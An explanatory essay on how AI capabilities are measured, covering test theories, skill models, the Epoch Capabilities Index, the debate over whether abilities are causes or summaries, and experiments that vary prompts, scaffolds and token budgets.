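Here φ is the observed score, θ is the true score and ε is random error. The errors are assumed to average zero and be unrelated to the true score. A student may misread one question and guess another correctly, but over enough questions such accidents cancel out. The best estimate of θ is therefore the unweighted average score across the questions. Jo and Wilson think that nearly all AI benchmarks rely on this theory without stating it. The threshold definition of capability from Balasubramanian and colleagues, which compares an average score with a baseline, also fits the theory. A higher score means that the model does better on average on this set of questions. If the benchmark's makers replace half of the questions with harder ones, θ falls even though the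 model is the same.

Item response theory separates the model from the questions. The probability that a model answers question i correctly is

P(correct) = σ(aᵢθ − bᵢ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The number bᵢ is the question's difficulty, and aᵢ is its discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. A higher θ means a better chance on every question with positive discrimination, including questions the model has not yet seen. Researchers often write the formula as σ(a(θ − b)) instead, which puts difficulty on the same scale as ability. A model then has a 50% chance on any question whose difficulty equals the model's ability.

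A test of two questions shows how this theory can disagree with the first one. Both questions have difficulty b = 0, but their discriminations are a = 2 and a = 0.5. Model A solves only the first question and model B only the second. Both score 50%, so under classical test theory they are equally able. In item response theory, a common estimate of ability is the maximum-likelihood one, the value of θ that makes the observed answers most probable. For model A, this is the value that maximises

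σ(2θ) × [1 − σ(0.5θ)],

the chance of solving the first question times the chance of missing the second. The maximum is at about θ = +0.86. Model B has the opposite pattern, and its estimate is about −0.86.

The estimates differ because, where the likelihood is highest, the sum of aᵢ × P(correct) over all the questions equals the sum of the discriminations of the questions the model solved. That second sum is 2 for model A and 0.5 for model B. If the discriminations were equal, the sums would be the same and the two estimates would both be zero. The second sum doesn't depend on difficulty, so on a fixed test with equal discriminations, a model that solves only the hardest question gets the same estimate as one that solves only the easiest. Difficulty matters when models answer different questions or when someone compares results across tests.

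Favouring model A makes some sense, because able models usually solve a highly discriminating question and weak ones usually miss it. But with only two questions, each estimate has a standard error of about 1.3, so the gap between them is very weak evidence that model A is more able.

Cognitive diagnostic models replace the single quantity θ with a list of skills, each of which a model has either mastered or not. The evaluator also draws up a table of the skills that each question requires. Jo and Wilson's example is 3 + 4 − 1, which requires addition and subtraction. The probability of a correct answer is

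P(correct) = 1 − s if η = 1, and g if η = 0,

where η is 1 if the model has what the question requires and 0 otherwise. The slip rate s covers test-takers who have the skills and still get the answer wrong, like the anxious student who knows the material. The guess rate g covers those who lack the skills and get it right anyway, by luck or by a shortcut.

The evaluator must also decide how skills combine. In the strict version, called DINA, a model needs every required skill:

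η = ∏ₖ Sₖ^(Qₖ),

where Sₖ is 1 if the model has mastered skill k, and Qₖ is 1 if the question requires it. A single missing skill makes the product zero. In the lenient version, DINO, any one of the listed skills is enough, so η = 1 − ∏ₖ (1 − Sₖ)^(Qₖ). Suppose that s is 10%, g is 20% and a model can add but not subtract. Its chance of answering 3 + 4 − 1 correctly is 20% under the strict version and 90% under the lenient one. The lenient version makes little sense for this sum, but it would suit 5 × 3, which one can solve either by multiplying or by adding 5 three times. Under both versions, a higher score on a skill means stronger evidence that the model has mastered it, provided that the evaluator's table is right.

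A Bayesian network skill model adds links between skills, since mastery of one may depend on mastery of another. The evaluator starts with a probability for each skill and updates it after every answer. Suppose half of all models can add, and 80% of those can also subtract, but only 10% of the rest can. Before any test, the chance that a given model can subtract is 45%. If it then answers one addition question correctly, with the same slip and guess rates as before, the chance that it can add rises from 50% to 82%. The chance that it can subtract also rises, from 45% to 67%, even though it has answered no subtraction questions. A higher score for a skill means that mastery is more probable given all the answers and the assumed links. If the links are wrong, good results on one skill will inflate the estimate for another.

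### Errors that do not average out

All of these theories require that, once ability is fixed, the remaining errors are random. Jo and Wilson consider this fairly reasonable for people but false of current AI systems, whose errors often depend on how someone words the question, which settings the software uses and what else is in the prompt. They rewrite classical test theory accordingly:

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

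The new terms are shifts in the score due to the wording x, settings h such as temperature, and the context c, such as a developer's hidden instructions. The letters s and g no longer stand for slips and guesses. A longer test shrinks the effect of ε but not of the other terms. Suppose a model scores ten points lower when prompts require the answer on its own line. A benchmark of ten thousand questions with this requirement would give a very precise score that is ten points too low.

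A test with only one wording per question can't separate ability from the effect of wording. A score of 70% could come from an ability of 60% and wording that added ten points, or from an ability of 80% and wording that took ten away. Benchmarks usually contain only one wording of each question, and the same few people or the same program wrote them all, so a quirk of style may shift results in the same direction across the whole test.

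Jo and Wilson correct for the effects of wording by asking each question in many ways and assuming that these effects average to zero over all the natural ways of asking it. The extra wordings help only if they represent natural usage better than the original did, so if the original was stilted, even a thousand paraphrases in the same style would not help.

This assumption also partly determines what "capability" means. Suppose a model scores 90% with one wording and 30% with each of nine others. If all ten wordings are equally natural, its ability on Jo and Wilson's account is the average, 36%, whereas Harding and Sharadin would report something close to 90%. A setting like temperature also has no obvious natural distribution, and Jo and Wilson held such settings fixed in their experiments.

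Systematic errors can also come from the model's training. Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, describe a model that lost nearly half its score on Big-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, after further pretraining. The model often gave the right answer but then kept writing, because a fault in the training process had stopped it from learning when to end a response. Repairing the fault, without changing the training data, raised the score from 25.14 to 66.44, higher than before the extra pretraining. A statistical model that allowed only for random error would have estimated a large loss of ability.

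Psychologists model how long people take to answer because speed reflects fluency and effort, but a language model's response time depends largely on hardware, network delays and server load. Jo and Wilson suggest using the number of tokens a model uses for reasoning instead. They would treat it as a sign of how readily the model uses computing power, which is closer to a propensity than to an ability.

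### Seven models under four theories

To show that the choice of theory matters in practice, Jo and Wilson tested seven small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, on eight tasks. Four were elementary language tasks, such as deciding which of two words has more letters or which one rhymes with "declare". The other four came from Big-Bench Hard and involved judging causation, recommending a film, checking whether an argument is valid and spotting sarcasm. Each question came in 20 wordings or formats, and these variations alone could move a model's average on a task by up to about 15 percentage points from its score on the original version.

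For item response theory, they used an adaptive test. The program starts with a guess at the model's ability and picks the question that would be most informative at that level. It asks the question in all 20 forms, updates the estimate and repeats until further questions barely improve the precision. The information from a question is proportional to

a²P(1 − P),

where P is the model's estimated chance of success. This is largest for highly discriminating questions that the model has an even chance of solving, since the evaluator learns little from an answer that is easy to predict.

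Classical test theory and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order, though item response theory separated some models with similar accuracy, using fewer questions. Their results differed more when comparing one model's ability across tasks. One Qwen model was as accurate at matching words to categories as at spotting sarcasm, but its estimated ability was lower for sarcasm. Jo and Wilson explain that the category questions were harder. They fixed the scale by assuming that abilities have a mean of zero and a variance of one across the models, so "harder" means harder for models like these seven, and people might well find the sarcasm questions harder.

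The skill-based theories produced different estimates of social reasoning from the same answers. The tested models did badly at recommending films, a task that Jo and Wilson had linked to social reasoning. In the cognitive diagnostic model, poor social reasoning was the only available explanation. The Bayesian network included a further skill, world knowledge, which affected both film recommendation and causal judgment. In that analysis, missing knowledge accounted for much of the failure, and the estimates of social reasoning were markedly higher, partly because the tested models had done better at sarcasm. Jo and Wilson had chosen the skills and the links themselves, and they don't claim that either diagnosis is correct. An evaluator could check by giving the tested models the relevant facts about each film and seeing whether the recommendations improve.

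Jo and Wilson consider two objections to their demand for an explicit theory. One is that some engineers use benchmarks to improve models quickly, so they want a score that is easy to compute and roughly tracks quality, and can tolerate some vagueness about what it measures. Jo and Wilson accept this use, but reply that even a rough score involves assumptions about which variation is noise, and that people later quote such scores as evidence about safety or general intelligence. Their reply seems right, but it is an argument against quoting the scores out of context and gives the engineers little reason to change their own practice.

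The other objection is that a benchmark should predict real-world outcomes, such as failures after release or user satisfaction, and need not measure any interpretable skill. Jo and Wilson agree that real outcomes are the final test, but they think a theory of capability helps explain what a benchmark predicts and where it may fail. They propose an "Evaluation Card" on which researchers state what a higher score means, what structure they assume in the tasks, and which sources of variation they averaged over or held fixed. Where possible, researchers would also check whether their conclusions hold under another theory.

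### Measuring the difficulty a model can handle

Some researchers want evaluators to stop reporting accuracy as the main result. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, distinguishes performance-oriented evaluation, which reports how well a system did on a test, from capability-oriented evaluation, which tries to measure the properties of the system that cause such results. If the test consists of mazes, a performance-oriented evaluation might report that a system solved 80% of them, while a capability-oriented one might report the size of the largest maze it can reliably solve. Adding a thousand easy mazes to the test would raise the percentage but should not change that size. Burden links capability-oriented evaluation to Harding and Sharadin's conditional analysis.

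The approach depends on a good understanding of what makes a task difficult. Burden imagines, for example, a chess program that beats the world champion and loses to an amateur. No single level of difficulty describes what the program can do, at least if we rank opponents in the usual way.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) carried out a large programme of this kind in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They wrote 18 scales for rating a question's demands, each running from 0 to "5+". Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning or understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two rate how unusual the question is, because a model may have memorised a common one, and how much work it involves, because ten easy sums in one question are harder to get entirely right than one. A nineteenth number records how hard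 the answer is to guess. A question asking where Sally will look for her marble, when she doesn't know that Anne has moved it, might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of the questions, its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people (0.86 on average, where 1 is perfect). The ratings showed that some benchmarks don't measure what their makers intended. For example, a set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also made considerable demands on most of the other scales.

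Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 language models on the questions. To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, for instance, they used only questions on which no other demand was rated higher. They plotted the model's success rate at each level, fitted a curve and defined the model's ability as the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model, answered 62% of these questions correctly and had an ability of 4.3. Repeating the hardest questions 500 times would pull its accuracy below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. A model with an ability of 4.3 will still get many questions at level 4 wrong.

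The profiles showed that larger models had more knowledge. Models trained to reason step by step were better at logic, mathematics and picking out relevant information. They were also better at understanding other minds, although only about 300 questions tested that.

A profile can in principle predict success on a new question. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and the question requires 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its second ability is too low. For their main predictions, Zhou and colleagues used a more flexible method, a random forest, which combines many decision trees. They trained it to predict from a question's 19 ratings whether a given model would answer correctly. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen question the model got right was given a higher probability of success than a randomly chosen one it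 got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Predicting from a model's overall accuracy alone also scores 0.5, because every question gets the same probability.

| Questions to predict | Average AUROC of the demand-based predictor | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| From tasks used in training | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| From entirely new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.04 |

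The calibration error is roughly the average gap between the predicted and actual success rates. A rival predictor, a language model fine-tuned on the text of the questions, did equally well on familiar tasks but fell to 0.79 on new tasks and much further on new benchmarks. It took 300 hours to train for each model, compared with four seconds for the forest.

These results are good evidence that the demand ratings capture much of what makes questions hard for language models. They are less direct evidence for the ability profiles, because the forest is trained on the ratings and the model's past successes and never uses the profile. The profiles of the strongest models are also partly extrapolated. OpenAI's o1, the best of the 15, often succeeded even at the top level, so the data don't include the level where its success rate falls to half. To fit the curves, Zhou and colleagues added an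 artificial point at level 20 with a success rate of zero and gave it half the total weight. Models released in 2026 are much stronger than o1, and measuring them properly would require harder questions.

Another limit is that people wrote the scales using human psychology as a guide. The "strawberry" question would presumably get low ratings on every scale, and the method can predict failures like that one only if the ratings distinguish such questions from those that models answer correctly.

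### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, takes almost the opposite approach and puts every model on one scale. Its Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combined 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Few models take all of them, so the statistics have to work out which benchmarks are harder from the models that took more than one. The method comes from item response theory, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula as

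expected score = σ(α[C − D]),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope, which corresponds to discrimination. A computer program estimates all of these numbers together from the scores and reports a 90% range for each model's capability. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The same increase in a model's index can raise its expected score much more on one benchmark than on another. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. When a model's index rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

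In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's index, up from 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to the 11 November issue of Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra then roughly tied the record. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that neither model met Epoch's standard for its own employees. Given the slopes and difficulties above, the expected score on WeirdML is 87% for a model at 169 and 91% for a model at 174. Both models should score over 99% on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI calls an index value "an abstract number" and publishes curves that convert it into expected scores.

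A single scale is useful because a test can't separate the best models once they all score near 100% on it. The index can still compare them with older models through a chain of other tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method, uses it to forecast capabilities and to look for sudden accelerations in progress.

The case for one scale is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks put the models in exactly the same order. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, which is only a modest difference.

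The scale still hides differences that matter to users. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index, but on the software engineering version it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. A programmer who chose by the overall index would have picked the weaker model for software engineering. A forum post, *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, raises a related problem with putting humans on the same scale. Some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, so no single order of difficulty fits both. The post proposes refitting the index with four abilities instead of one.

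Lee's figure of 166 for GPT-6 Astra is also three points below the one in the November newsletter. Epoch AI refits the index as new results come in, which may explain the difference. Zhou and colleagues object to item response theory because its estimate of one model's ability depends on which other models and benchmarks are in the data, and in AI both change within months. Their own ability estimates depend only on one model's answers and the demand ratings, although those ratings would change if a different model produced them.

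### Whether the ability is a cause or a summary

An index value of 174 could refer to something inside Claude Fable 5.2 that makes it good at many tests, or it could summarise its results on those tests, as a consumer price index summarises the prices of bread and rent. Psychologists have had the same argument about human intelligence. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) defended the realist view that researchers who use latent variable models are committed to a quantity that exists independently of the test and causes differences in the scores.

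One of their arguments is that a researcher who uses item response theory assumes that the ability exists, because the model treats the answers as depending on it. In a price index, or a measure of social status that combines income and education, the score depends on the items that go into it. For example, a pay rise increases a person's status score, but an increase in the score doesn't cause a pay rise.

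They also pointed out that researchers talk about estimating an ability and getting it wrong. If an ability were only a summary of test scores, an estimate of it could be wrong only through an arithmetical mistake. And if the test defined the ability, two different tests would measure two different abilities. Epoch AI compares models that took different benchmarks, which is easier to justify if all the benchmarks measure the same thing.

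In *The Concept of Validity* (2004), Borsboom and colleagues argued that a test is valid for measuring an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. By this standard, a high correlation between two "reasoning" benchmarks doesn't make either a valid test of reasoning. Among schoolchildren of different ages, for example, height correlates with vocabulary because older children are taller and know more words. Similarly, newer language models have usually been trained with more computing power and data than older ones, which could raise their scores in law and mathematics together even if the two skills have nothing in common inside the network.

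The instrumental reply is that evaluators don't need a real cause as long as the ability estimate predicts well. Burden offers many of the arguments for this view, though he also describes capabilities as causes. He notes that science uses many quantities that nobody observes directly, such as gravity, and that treating an abstraction as a thing is not always a fallacy. It can be justified if researchers share an understanding of what the abstraction means and if tests of it are valid, which includes predicting later results. Universities use entrance exams because they expect the marks to predict how students will do, and Burden thinks that evaluations of AI systems have the same purpose.

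The instrumental reply is enough for many decisions. A company choosing between two models for routine work similar to the benchmarks needs only a forecast, whether or not "capability" refers to anything in the network. The reply is weaker when conditions change. Zhou and colleagues' predictor got worse as the questions became less like the ones it had learned from, and a user could not have predicted the size of the decline from its performance on the old questions.

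If the realist is right that one underlying ability causes the scores, training that raises this ability should raise the expected score on every benchmark in the index, by amounts that depend on the slopes. If the index is only a summary, as the instrumentalist holds, a developer could raise it by training on a few benchmarks without changing scores on the others. Comparing finished models with one another can't show which view is right. Borsboom and colleagues recognised this problem in the human case, warning that a quantity that explains differences between people need not correspond to anything that operates within a single person.

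## Experiments that change the test and leave the model alone

*Tell me why*, a review of research on episodic memory, describes an experiment that the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik reported in 1930. Three groups of hungry rats ran the same maze every day. The first group found food at the end from the first day and steadily improved. The second never found food and improved only a little. The third found no food until the eleventh day, but soon afterward made as few errors as the first group, and then did even better. These rats had apparently been learning the maze for ten days without showing it, which psychologists call latent learning.

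The other two groups rule out simpler explanations. The rats with food from the start needed many days to get good at the maze, so the third group is very unlikely to have learned it in one or two rewarded runs. The rats that never found food show that more time in the maze alone would not have produced the same improvement.

Evaluators use the same design on language models. They keep the model fixed, change the conditions and see whether an ability appears. They have an advantage over Tolman and Honzik, whose rats learned something from every run through the maze. A model's parameters stay the same from one prompt to the next, so evaluators can test an identical model under many conditions. If its score rises, the change in conditions must be responsible. Evaluators still have to check that the new conditions didn't supply the answers.

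### Answers that models give only on request

Shigemura's *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) reports an experiment similar to the one with the rats. It tested whether models offer solutions that have no causal mechanism, such as divine intervention, an unexplained coincidence or an obstacle that vanishes for no reason. Shigemura wrote ten scenarios, including a conflict between people and a shortage of time, and turned each into a request for a short story and a request for practical advice. Three models (GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro) answered each request five times, and none of the 300 answers contained such a solution. When Shigemura asked directly for examples, each model supplied them in 24 to 26 of 30 trials (80% to 87%).

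The second part was exploratory, since Shigemura had not registered a plan for it in advance and counted the results afterwards. It also set a different task, because the direct requests asked for examples and the original ones asked for stories or advice. Someone can list miraculous endings without being able to write a story around one, although few people would doubt that these models can do both. A closer match to Tolman and Honzik's design would keep the story prompts and add a sentence allowing supernatural endings, as Shigemura suggests for future work.

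The zero is also less surprising than it looks. Shigemura was the only judge and counted a solution as causal if it made sense within the logic of the story, so a spell that followed the story's own rules of magic would probably have counted. Shigemura thinks the training that makes models helpful and harmless may suppress non-causal endings. But the experiment included no models without that training and no stories by people, who may not often write such endings either. The experiment is better evidence of the models' propensity than of its causes. It also shows that not seeing a model do something in ordinary use reveals little about whether it can.

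### Asking about grammar and reading the probabilities

An evaluator can sometimes test a language model without asking it a question, by using its token probabilities to see which of two sentences it makes more likely. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared this method with asking the model directly. For example, they could give a model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and check whether "are" was more probable than "is", or they could put the same words inside a question about which word was most likely to come next. To answer the question well, the model has to interpret it as well as handle the grammar.

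They tested six models, the largest of which were versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, on four tasks. In one, the models chose whether "arrow" or "interview" was the more plausible ending for "The archer released the". In others, they judged whether a sentence was good English or chose the better of two sentences. With a few exceptions, reading the probabilities gave the best results. The correlation between the two methods weakened as the tasks and prompts became less like plain word prediction.

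Hu and Levy concluded that a model's failure when prompted is not conclusive evidence that it lacks the grammatical knowledge being tested. Some linguists had inferred this lack from prompts. One of them, Roni Katzir, had argued that a language model's behaviour directly reflects its competence, because extra time and resources don't help it recover from a mistake as they help a person. Hu and Levy suggested instead that the probabilities a model assigns to sentences show its competence, and its answers to prompts show its performance. Katzir's premise has since become harder to defend, because many models now do better when they can use more tokens to reason. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, also considers it premature to dismiss language models as irrelevant to linguistics on the grounds that they capture only performance.

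Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, borrowed the idea of task demands from research on children. A task demand is a challenge that a test imposes beyond the ability it is meant to measure, such as having to remember instructions. Demands are different from difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test more difficult, while putting the same sums into word problems changes its demands. Task demands hinder younger children more than older ones, and Hu and Frank predicted that they would also hinder weaker models more than stronger ones.

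Hu and Frank tested 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on four kinds of task, each in a more and a less demanding form. One task used trick questions, such as how much a coat costs if a chair and a coat together cost $13 and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer is $3, but the right one is $1.50. In the demanding form, the model had to write the answer. In the less demanding form, they checked which of the two answers the model gave a higher probability. The performance gap between the two forms tended to be smaller in larger models, and this pattern was statistically significant for every task except the trick questions. They also tested one model at ten points during its training on two of the tasks, and the less demanding tests revealed abilities earlier. The model size or stage of training at which an ability seems to appear therefore depends partly on the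 test.

Later results complicate the idea that asking is just a worse way of measuring the same thing. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 models, the largest with 405 billion parameters, on about a thousand pairs of sentences. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when judged by their probabilities, but larger ones did better when asked. Both methods were fairly accurate, yet they agreed surprisingly little. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was about 0.25. For example, two methods that each pick the right sentence 90% of the time would agree on 82% of pairs if their mistakes were unrelated, and on 86.5% with a kappa of 0.25.

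Song and colleagues then looked for evidence that a model's answers are based on its own probabilities. If they are, the answers should predict that model's probabilities better than they predict those of a nearly identical model, such as the same model trained from a different random starting point. They found no such advantage. They concluded that the knowledge models use to answer questions about grammar is real, but distinct from the knowledge they use to assign probabilities to sentences. On this view, a prompt that asks for a judgment tests a different ability from the competence that Hu and Levy had in mind, rather than measuring that competence imprecisely.

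*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) points out that a sentence's probability reflects both its grammar and how likely people are to express its message. "The moon emerges" and "The moons emerge" are both grammatical, but people on Earth have much less reason to write the second. Researchers therefore compare sentences that differ as little as possible except in grammar.

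Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, extended the comparison to 101 languages. They used 121,305 pairs of sentences that differ in one inflection, such as "acts" and "act". They also compared pretrained models with post-trained versions, which have been further trained to act as assistants. The table gives the average percentage of pairs that the largest model in each family got right, where guessing would score 50%.

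| Model | Pretrained, probabilities | Pretrained, asked | Post-trained, probabilities | Post-trained, asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 84.2 | 73.2 | 79.5 | 74.0 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 85.6 | 84.4 | 76.1 | 82.3 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 80.9 | 54.5 | 79.2 | 57.3 |
| Qwen 3 (30B) | 80.4 | 71.4 | 78.1 | 68.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 (35B) | 83.5 | 81.9 | 82.4 | 80.5 |
| TinyAya (3.35B) | 76.7 | 55.0 | 74.6 | 54.8 |

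Llama 3's probabilities are nearly as good as those of much larger models, but an evaluator who only asked it questions would think it knew almost no grammar in most of these languages. After post-training, Gemma 4 does better when asked than when judged by its probabilities. That is mainly because its score on probabilities fell by 9.5 percentage points, while its score on answers fell by only 2. The test itself could have caused part of the larger drop, because Chen and Jumelet scored sentences for the post-trained models inside those models' chat format.

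Even when a test asks no question, the text before each test item can affect the results. Chen and Jumelet put a short sentence before each pair, such as the German for "This is a sentence in German". In post-trained models, this raised the average accuracy measured from probabilities from 78.3% to 80.6%. The gains came mostly in languages with little text on the web, and were close to zero in the most common ones. All of these results concern agreement, such as that between a subject and its verb, which is a small part of grammar.

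### Equal instructions for people and models

Comparisons between humans and machines are especially prone to uneven conditions. *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* summarises Firestone's three recommendations for fairer comparisons: limit machines like humans, limit humans like machines, and adapt the task to the species performing it. Suppose a quirk in the training images leads a network to identify objects by texture, whereas people rely more on shape. The difference may reveal more about those images than about what such networks can learn. But the same article leaves open whether unfair tests explain most of the differences between human and machine vision.

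Andrew Lampinen's 2023 paper *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* revisited earlier research that had found people better than language models at handling sentences in which one clause sits inside another. The people had received instructions and practice, but the models had received neither. Lampinen gave large models a prompt with a few worked examples, which was much less material than the people had seen. The models then did better than the people had, and could also handle sentences with deeper nesting than the people had been given. Lampinen also reanalysed the human data and found that people may have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences at first.

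The worked examples may have taught the models the task instead of revealing an ability. If so, the same is true of the practice that people received, and a fair comparison should allow both or neither. Whether to allow them depends on what the test is meant to find out. A law firm that wants to know whether a model could replace a newly hired lawyer should give it the style guide and sample contracts that the lawyer would get. If the firm's clients will type one-line requests into the model, a test with one-line requests is more relevant, even if it puts the model at a disadvantage.

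### Tools, scaffolds and token budgets

Test conditions matter even more when a model has to act over many steps. In such tests, an evaluator can keep the model fixed and change the scaffold around it.

An early experiment of this kind used SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from public software projects. In *SWE-agent* (2024), Yang, Jimenez and colleagues reported that GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.3% of the problems when a program fetched files that looked relevant and asked it for a correction. The same model solved 12.5% with a scaffold that let it search the project, edit files and run code. The scaffold didn't contain the solutions, so the model must have been able to do more of the work than the simpler test had shown, but only when it had the means to explore the project and try things out.

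A larger token budget can also raise a model's score. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, published in March 2026, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute tested models on simulated attacks against computer networks. One scenario was a 32-step attack on a company's network. Raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million per attempt improved results by up to 59%, and the researchers saw no sign of a plateau. Newer models also got further on the same budget. At 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, from 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8.

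When success is still rising at the largest budget tested, the highest score is a lower bound on what the model can do with a larger budget. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million tokens would have reported a limit set by the test's token budget. A result at a fixed budget shouldn't be reported as the most the model can do, but it is still useful for comparing models or for estimating what an attacker with a certain amount of money could achieve.

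If a model drafts excellent contracts in a scaffold that gives it a library of approved clauses and checks for undefined terms, the results show only what the model and scaffold can do together. To find out how much the model contributes, an evaluator could put a weaker model in the same scaffold, or remove the clause library and the checker one at a time.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

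In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which used puzzles of gradually increasing size to test models trained to reason at length before answering. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 255 for 8 disks, 1,023 for 10 and 32,767 for 15.

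The models did well on small puzzles, but above a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also began to use fewer reasoning tokens, although they had plenty left. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi did not prevent this drop in accuracy. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that such models have a basic limitation in carrying out exact procedures and fail to develop general problem-solving skills.

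*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply by Alex Lawsen with the Claude Opus model listed as a co-author, appeared within days and argued that the test was at fault. Writing out every move for the largest towers would exceed the models' output limits, and some models had stated that they were cutting the list short. Another puzzle, about ferrying people across a river, had no solution in its larger versions because the boat held only three people, but the Apple researchers had scored the models as failing them. In the reply's own test, several models wrote a correct program to print the moves for 15 disks when asked for that instead of the moves themselves.

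Lawsen later explained that the reply had started as a joke and contained mistakes, but the objection about the river puzzle is sound, because failures on impossible questions give no evidence about ability. The argument about output limits is weaker. At roughly ten tokens a move, the solution for 10 disks takes about 10,000 tokens. The models could use up to 64,000, yet their accuracy had already collapsed by that size. Asking for a program also changes the task, since the program for the disk puzzle appears in many textbooks and a model may have memorised it.

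*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, also from 2025, tested both explanations. The models solved river-crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs of people, as long as the puzzles had solutions. On the Tower of Hanoi, they still had trouble at around 8 disks even when they could work through the puzzle in stages, which makes the output limit much less important. So the test seems to have caused the river-crossing failures, but the Tower of Hanoi failures were at least partly due to the models' own limitations.

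Even the second failure doesn't show that the models couldn't follow the procedure. If a model gets each move right with a probability of 99.9%, independently of the others, and can't correct mistakes, its chance of a perfect solution is 0.999 raised to the number of moves. That is 77% for 8 disks, 36% for 10 and practically zero for 15. Accuracy on whole puzzles can therefore fall steeply while reliability on each move stays just as high. This doesn't explain why the models reasoned less as the puzzles grew, and their real errors were probably not independent.

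*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., November 2025) showed how a scaffold could correct such errors. The scaffold split the solution of a 20-disk tower into single moves, gave a small OpenAI model the procedure and the current position, and chose each move by a vote among several answers. Together they completed all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. The model could reliably perform each step, but the scaffold kept track of the position and corrected the model's errors. Someone who counts those jobs as part of solving the puzzle will still say that the model alone couldn't solve it.

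### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Changing the test can also show that an apparent ability was never there. In the early 1900s, a German horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst varied the conditions and found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or stood out of sight. Hans had been responding to small movements that people made as he reached the right number.

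Machine learning systems pick up similar cues. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* describes a system that learned to identify skin cancer in photographs partly by looking for a ruler, because photos of harmless growths were less likely to include one. Evaluators can correct for this by breaking the link between the cue and the right answer, for example by testing the system on photos of harmless growths next to rulers.

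*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) changed the test for models that had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One of these models, BERT, was right about 84% of the time on a standard benchmark. McCoy and colleagues suspected that such models were using shortcuts, such as answering yes whenever the first sentence contained all the words of the second. That usually works, but "The doctor paid the actor" doesn't follow from "The doctor was paid by the actor". On new examples where the shortcut gave the wrong answer, the models did far worse than chance. The original benchmark had too few such examples to reveal the problem.

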